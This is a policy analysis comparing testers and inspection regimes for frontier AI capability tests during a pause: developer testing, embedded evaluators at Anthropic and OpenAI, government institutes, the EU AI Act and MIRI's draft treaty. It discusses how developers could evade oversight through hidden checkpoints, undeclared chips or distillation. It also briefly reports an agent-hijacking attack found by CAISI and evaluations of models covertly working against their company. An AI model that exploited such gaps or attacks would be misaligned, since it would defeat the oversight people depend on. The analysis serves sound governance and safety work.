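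For an open-weight model, the last useful moment to test is before publication. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned it as an attacker would, to see whether it could be pushed over the thresholds in OpenAI's safety policy. METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, but OpenAI set the review's narrow scope and METR needed its approval to publish. The test is the right one for a legal requirement, but those review terms would be too weak.

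A downloadable model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train will run on a few. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models, as of mid-2025, that were trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, their treaty's limit. They accept that people will keep using the downloadable ones and aim only to prevent large modifications. A government institute could still retest the best of these models as new methods appear. It could not recall a model that crossed the capability threshold, but it would learn how much time was left before other downloadable models crossed it. It could also tighten the test for the next release.

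### Choosing the testers

The developer, an outside evaluator working inside the company, a government institute and an international inspectorate could each do the testing. They differ most in how much they can see and how freely they can report it.

| Tester | Access | Skill | Independence | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Everything | Knows its own model best | None | Hours or days |
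| Embedded evaluator | Most internal systems, on the company's terms | High, but few people | Partial, since the company invites it | Days or weeks |
| Government institute | What companies offer or the law compels | Strong on hacking and weapons | Free of the company, exposed to politics | Weeks or months |
| International inspectorate | What a treaty grants | Nobody has built one yet | Free of any one company, dependent on member states | Probably the slowest |

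The developer has to do the routine testing, because only its own staff can test a checkpoint on the day they save it. The other three can check the developer's work.

Anthropic has gone furthest in letting outsiders test its models. On 15 October 2026 it announced that six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in a few narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they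 were justified.

Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits to the evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks of its architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, although the company says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify doing so. METR also keeps the embedded team's work from its other staff. Under a pause, hiding the architecture would leave a serious gap, because forecasts from small models may fail for a new design, and an evaluator who can't see the design can't tell whether the forecast applies.

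Anthropic says an evaluator needs expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Independence is the weakest of the four because, as Reuters notes, the companies choose who reviews them. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it can risk displeasing a company, but it still needs an invitation to do a review. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, has less freedom because it needs the company's approval to publish.

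There are also few independent testers. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." If the six had to test Heron for four forbidden abilities every two days during its post-training, they would run 28 sets of tests in a fortnight, each with its own tools and fine-tuning. They could only spot-check the developer's results.

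Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside the largest banks, but admits that the parallel isn't perfect. Those examiners work for an authority that can give the bank orders, whereas METR can publish its findings but can't require Anthropic to act on them.

OpenAI's version is weaker. Sam Altman pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes these as short pilots. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. The assessors have no access to the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits which staff they may talk to. Apollo may not publish anything it learned from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or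 Apollo can establish it independently. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said the structure makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants to. They have a grievance, but under these terms assessors may indeed see little without permission.

None of these four organisations has the job of finding out whether a model is above a capability line, which is as much of a problem for a pause as the terms of their assessments. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Apollo will ask whether models could covertly work against the company, and Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire studies the insides of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. These are sensible topics, and a capability inspector would want the access METR has to checkpoints from the big run.

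According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says the agreements also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the voluntary accord on 29 September. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The auditor would assess a company's safety controls, so a company with excellent controls could presumably pass even if its model were far above any reasonable capability threshold.

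Government institutes bring skills that companies may lack. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the CAISI team found two new security flaws and at first thought attackers couldn't exploit them. The team later combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the AI agent, and the attack worked about half the time. But CAISI and Britain's AISI, which ran the network attack tests on Claude Mythos Preview, both work by agreement with the companies. A developer that thought it was close to a forbidden level could stop agreeing to the tests.

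Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models without needing a company's consent. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, ask for access to source code, and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These are the strongest powers of any regulator in this comparison. But they centre on models that companies put on the European market, and the Act gives the Commission no express power to stop a training run.

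The main worry about government testers is political bias. The AI Futures Project warns that a government could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company it dislikes, which is harder with a compute-based slowdown that applies equally to every frontier company. Capability tests are between the two in how easily they can be abused, since an institute could try harder to elicit a dangerous ability from one company's model than from another's. Fixing the token budget and the amount of fine-tuning in advance, and publishing both, would limit this bias.

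Testing works best when the developer tests every checkpoint, embedded evaluators rerun a sample of the tests, and a government institute has the power to stop the run. Amodei asked for part of this on 30 November, when he called for mandatory testing by government agencies or third parties and for risk assessments that cover models used only inside companies, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A developer should still be held responsible for a breach that its evaluator missed, because otherwise it would have an incentive to choose the most lenient evaluator.

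### Inspectors who can halt a run

One proposal sets two compute thresholds for training runs. Above the lower one, state or international inspectors must oversee the run while it happens. Above the higher one, the run is forbidden unless a large majority of an expert board finds the safety case convincing and every government in the arrangement agrees.

The inspectors test for dangerous capabilities at several points during training, and the developer has to set aside a fixed share of the run's compute for the tests. If that share were 5%, Heron's inspectors would have had 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or about $3.5 million at MIRI's price. Inspectors may order a halt at any point if the model's growing danger seems to outstrip the developer's safeguards, and the developer can appeal. Under the proposal, inspectors should ideally know frontier AI well, but they may not inspect a current or former employer.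 Few people with that knowledge exist outside the leading companies, so many inspectors would probably be examining their former employers' rivals.

Under the proposal's unusual counting rule, a model's total compute includes that of any base model it started from and of any model that generated its training data, traced back to September 2021. Finch's total would automatically include Heron's compute, and so would the total of anything trained on Finch. Text that provably existed before September 2021 is exempt. This rule closes the distillation gap but may be too strict. Much of the text on the web since then comes from language models, so a strict reading would add the compute of several large models to almost anything trained on recent web pages. Counting only outputs that a developer collects deliberately would be more practical but easier to evade.

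Both thresholds would rise slightly every day on a published schedule, to avoid a sudden jump in capabilities when a pause ends. A board of experts could vote to lower them quickly after a discovery that makes training more efficient. This would partly address the progress that companies accumulate under a limit, if the board learns of the discovery.

The inspectors weigh danger against precautions, so a developer with strong precautions could go on training a model that can attack power grids. As it stands, this arrangement is not a pause defined by capability. A regulator could make it one by telling the inspectors to halt any run that reaches a written capability threshold. Under that rule, inspectors who stayed through Heron's post-training could have halted it within days of the first successful attack, which the monthly tests missed.

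### MIRI's draft treaty

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also puts inspectors at the training site, but mainly to enforce limits on compute. The treaty bans runs above 10^24 FLOP. Before any run above 10^22 FLOP, the government concerned must send an international technical body all the training code and data and an estimate of the compute. The run can go ahead only if one inspector representing the United States and one representing China are both physically present and approve it in writing. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list, and the inspectors may not carry data out of the building.

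The treaty lets its technical body use judgement about capability. The body can ask for checkpoints, including the finished model, and can pause a run or a whole class of runs if it sees "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The United States and China can each veto the body's decisions. Its director can lower a compute threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the governing council approves it.

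The design depends on tracking chips. Within 120 days, governments would have to find every cluster with more computing capacity than sixteen H100 chips and move it into declared, monitored sites. They would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Sixteen H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so someone with an undeclared cluster of the permitted size could exceed the monitoring threshold but would struggle to reach the ban threshold. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find clusters of 100,000 chips and could probably find clusters of 10,000, but that the task may become quite difficult below 100.

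The difficulty of predicting capability is one reason to count compute. Past treaties suggest another, which matters more between rival states than within one country. Negotiators often put numbers in treaties to avoid later arguments over what words mean. In 1974, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. If American evaluators say that a Chinese model can attack a power grid, Chinese evaluators can reply that the Americans gave it too much help. The two sides can also argue about FLOP, but they have chip counts and running times to check.

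The treaty has serious drawbacks. It would have stopped Heron, but also every harmless model of Heron's size that had no exemption. American companies would have to show their training code and data to Chinese officials, and Chinese companies would have to show theirs to American officials. Barnett also concedes that limits on research, if they target human researchers, would work far less well once AI systems can do the research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet. A capability-defined pause between the same two countries would still need nearly all of the treaty's verification measures, because each country would want to know that the other had declared every model for testing.

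### What an inspector must confirm beyond a score

A score measures how one model file did on one test. Before relying on it, an inspector has to know that the file is the model the developer trained, that the developer hasn't hidden a stronger one, and that the testers tried hard enough to draw out the model's capabilities.

The first of these is the easiest to check today. A computer can reduce the file of weights to a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single number. The inspector compares the fingerprint taken at the test with one taken from the copy on the company's servers. An inspector who reaches the model only over the internet can't do this and has to trust the company. Checking the model's name isn't enough, because versions with the same name can differ in capability. The newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview was twice as successful at AISI's network attack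 as the one before. The fingerprint also has to cover the final version, because if the developer keeps training after the test, the result applies to an older model.

To check that the weights came from the declared run, which a fingerprint doesn't show, the inspector could repeat a short stretch of training from one saved checkpoint and see whether the result roughly matches the next checkpoint. Repeating one day of Heron's pretraining would cost about $670,000. The inspector would also need the developer's code, data and chips, which nobody outside a company can demand today for this purpose.

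Inspectors can partly check elicitation by reading the records of failed attempts, repairing faulty tools and fine-tuning a copy of the model themselves, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b. The CAISI case is a warning, because competent testers first judged two real flaws harmless and changed their minds only after more work. A second team with its own methods can now check elicitation reasonably well for hacking. This is much harder for biology, because the trials that would settle the matter are too slow and too small.

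To confirm that a company has no hidden training run, an inspector must account for all of its chips. A developer with 100,000 H100s running at half their rated speed performs about 3.8 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. Heron's pretraining would use 16% of that, and the rest could hide five more runs of the same size unless the inspector knew what the other chips were doing. An error of 2.6% in the accounts would be enough to hide Heron's post-training. Companies know how they use their chips, but no outsider routinely audits those records, and most of the work will be serving customers or running experiments, which can be hard to tell apart from training. Scher and colleagues would keep inspectors in the data centres until chips can securely report their own use. They rely on an outside estimate that such chips are two to five years away, with less secure versions possible in months.

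No method available today can rule out a hidden checkpoint. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and points out that a country could delete every copy of a dangerous model and still be unable to prove it to others. Inspectors would have the same difficulty checking whether a company that declared nine checkpoints had kept a tenth. Staff might report it, so protecting and rewarding whistleblowers would probably help more than any technical test. An inspector could also look for traces of a stronger model in the company's work, such as code or training data that none of the declared models could have produced, but these would only be grounds for a search.
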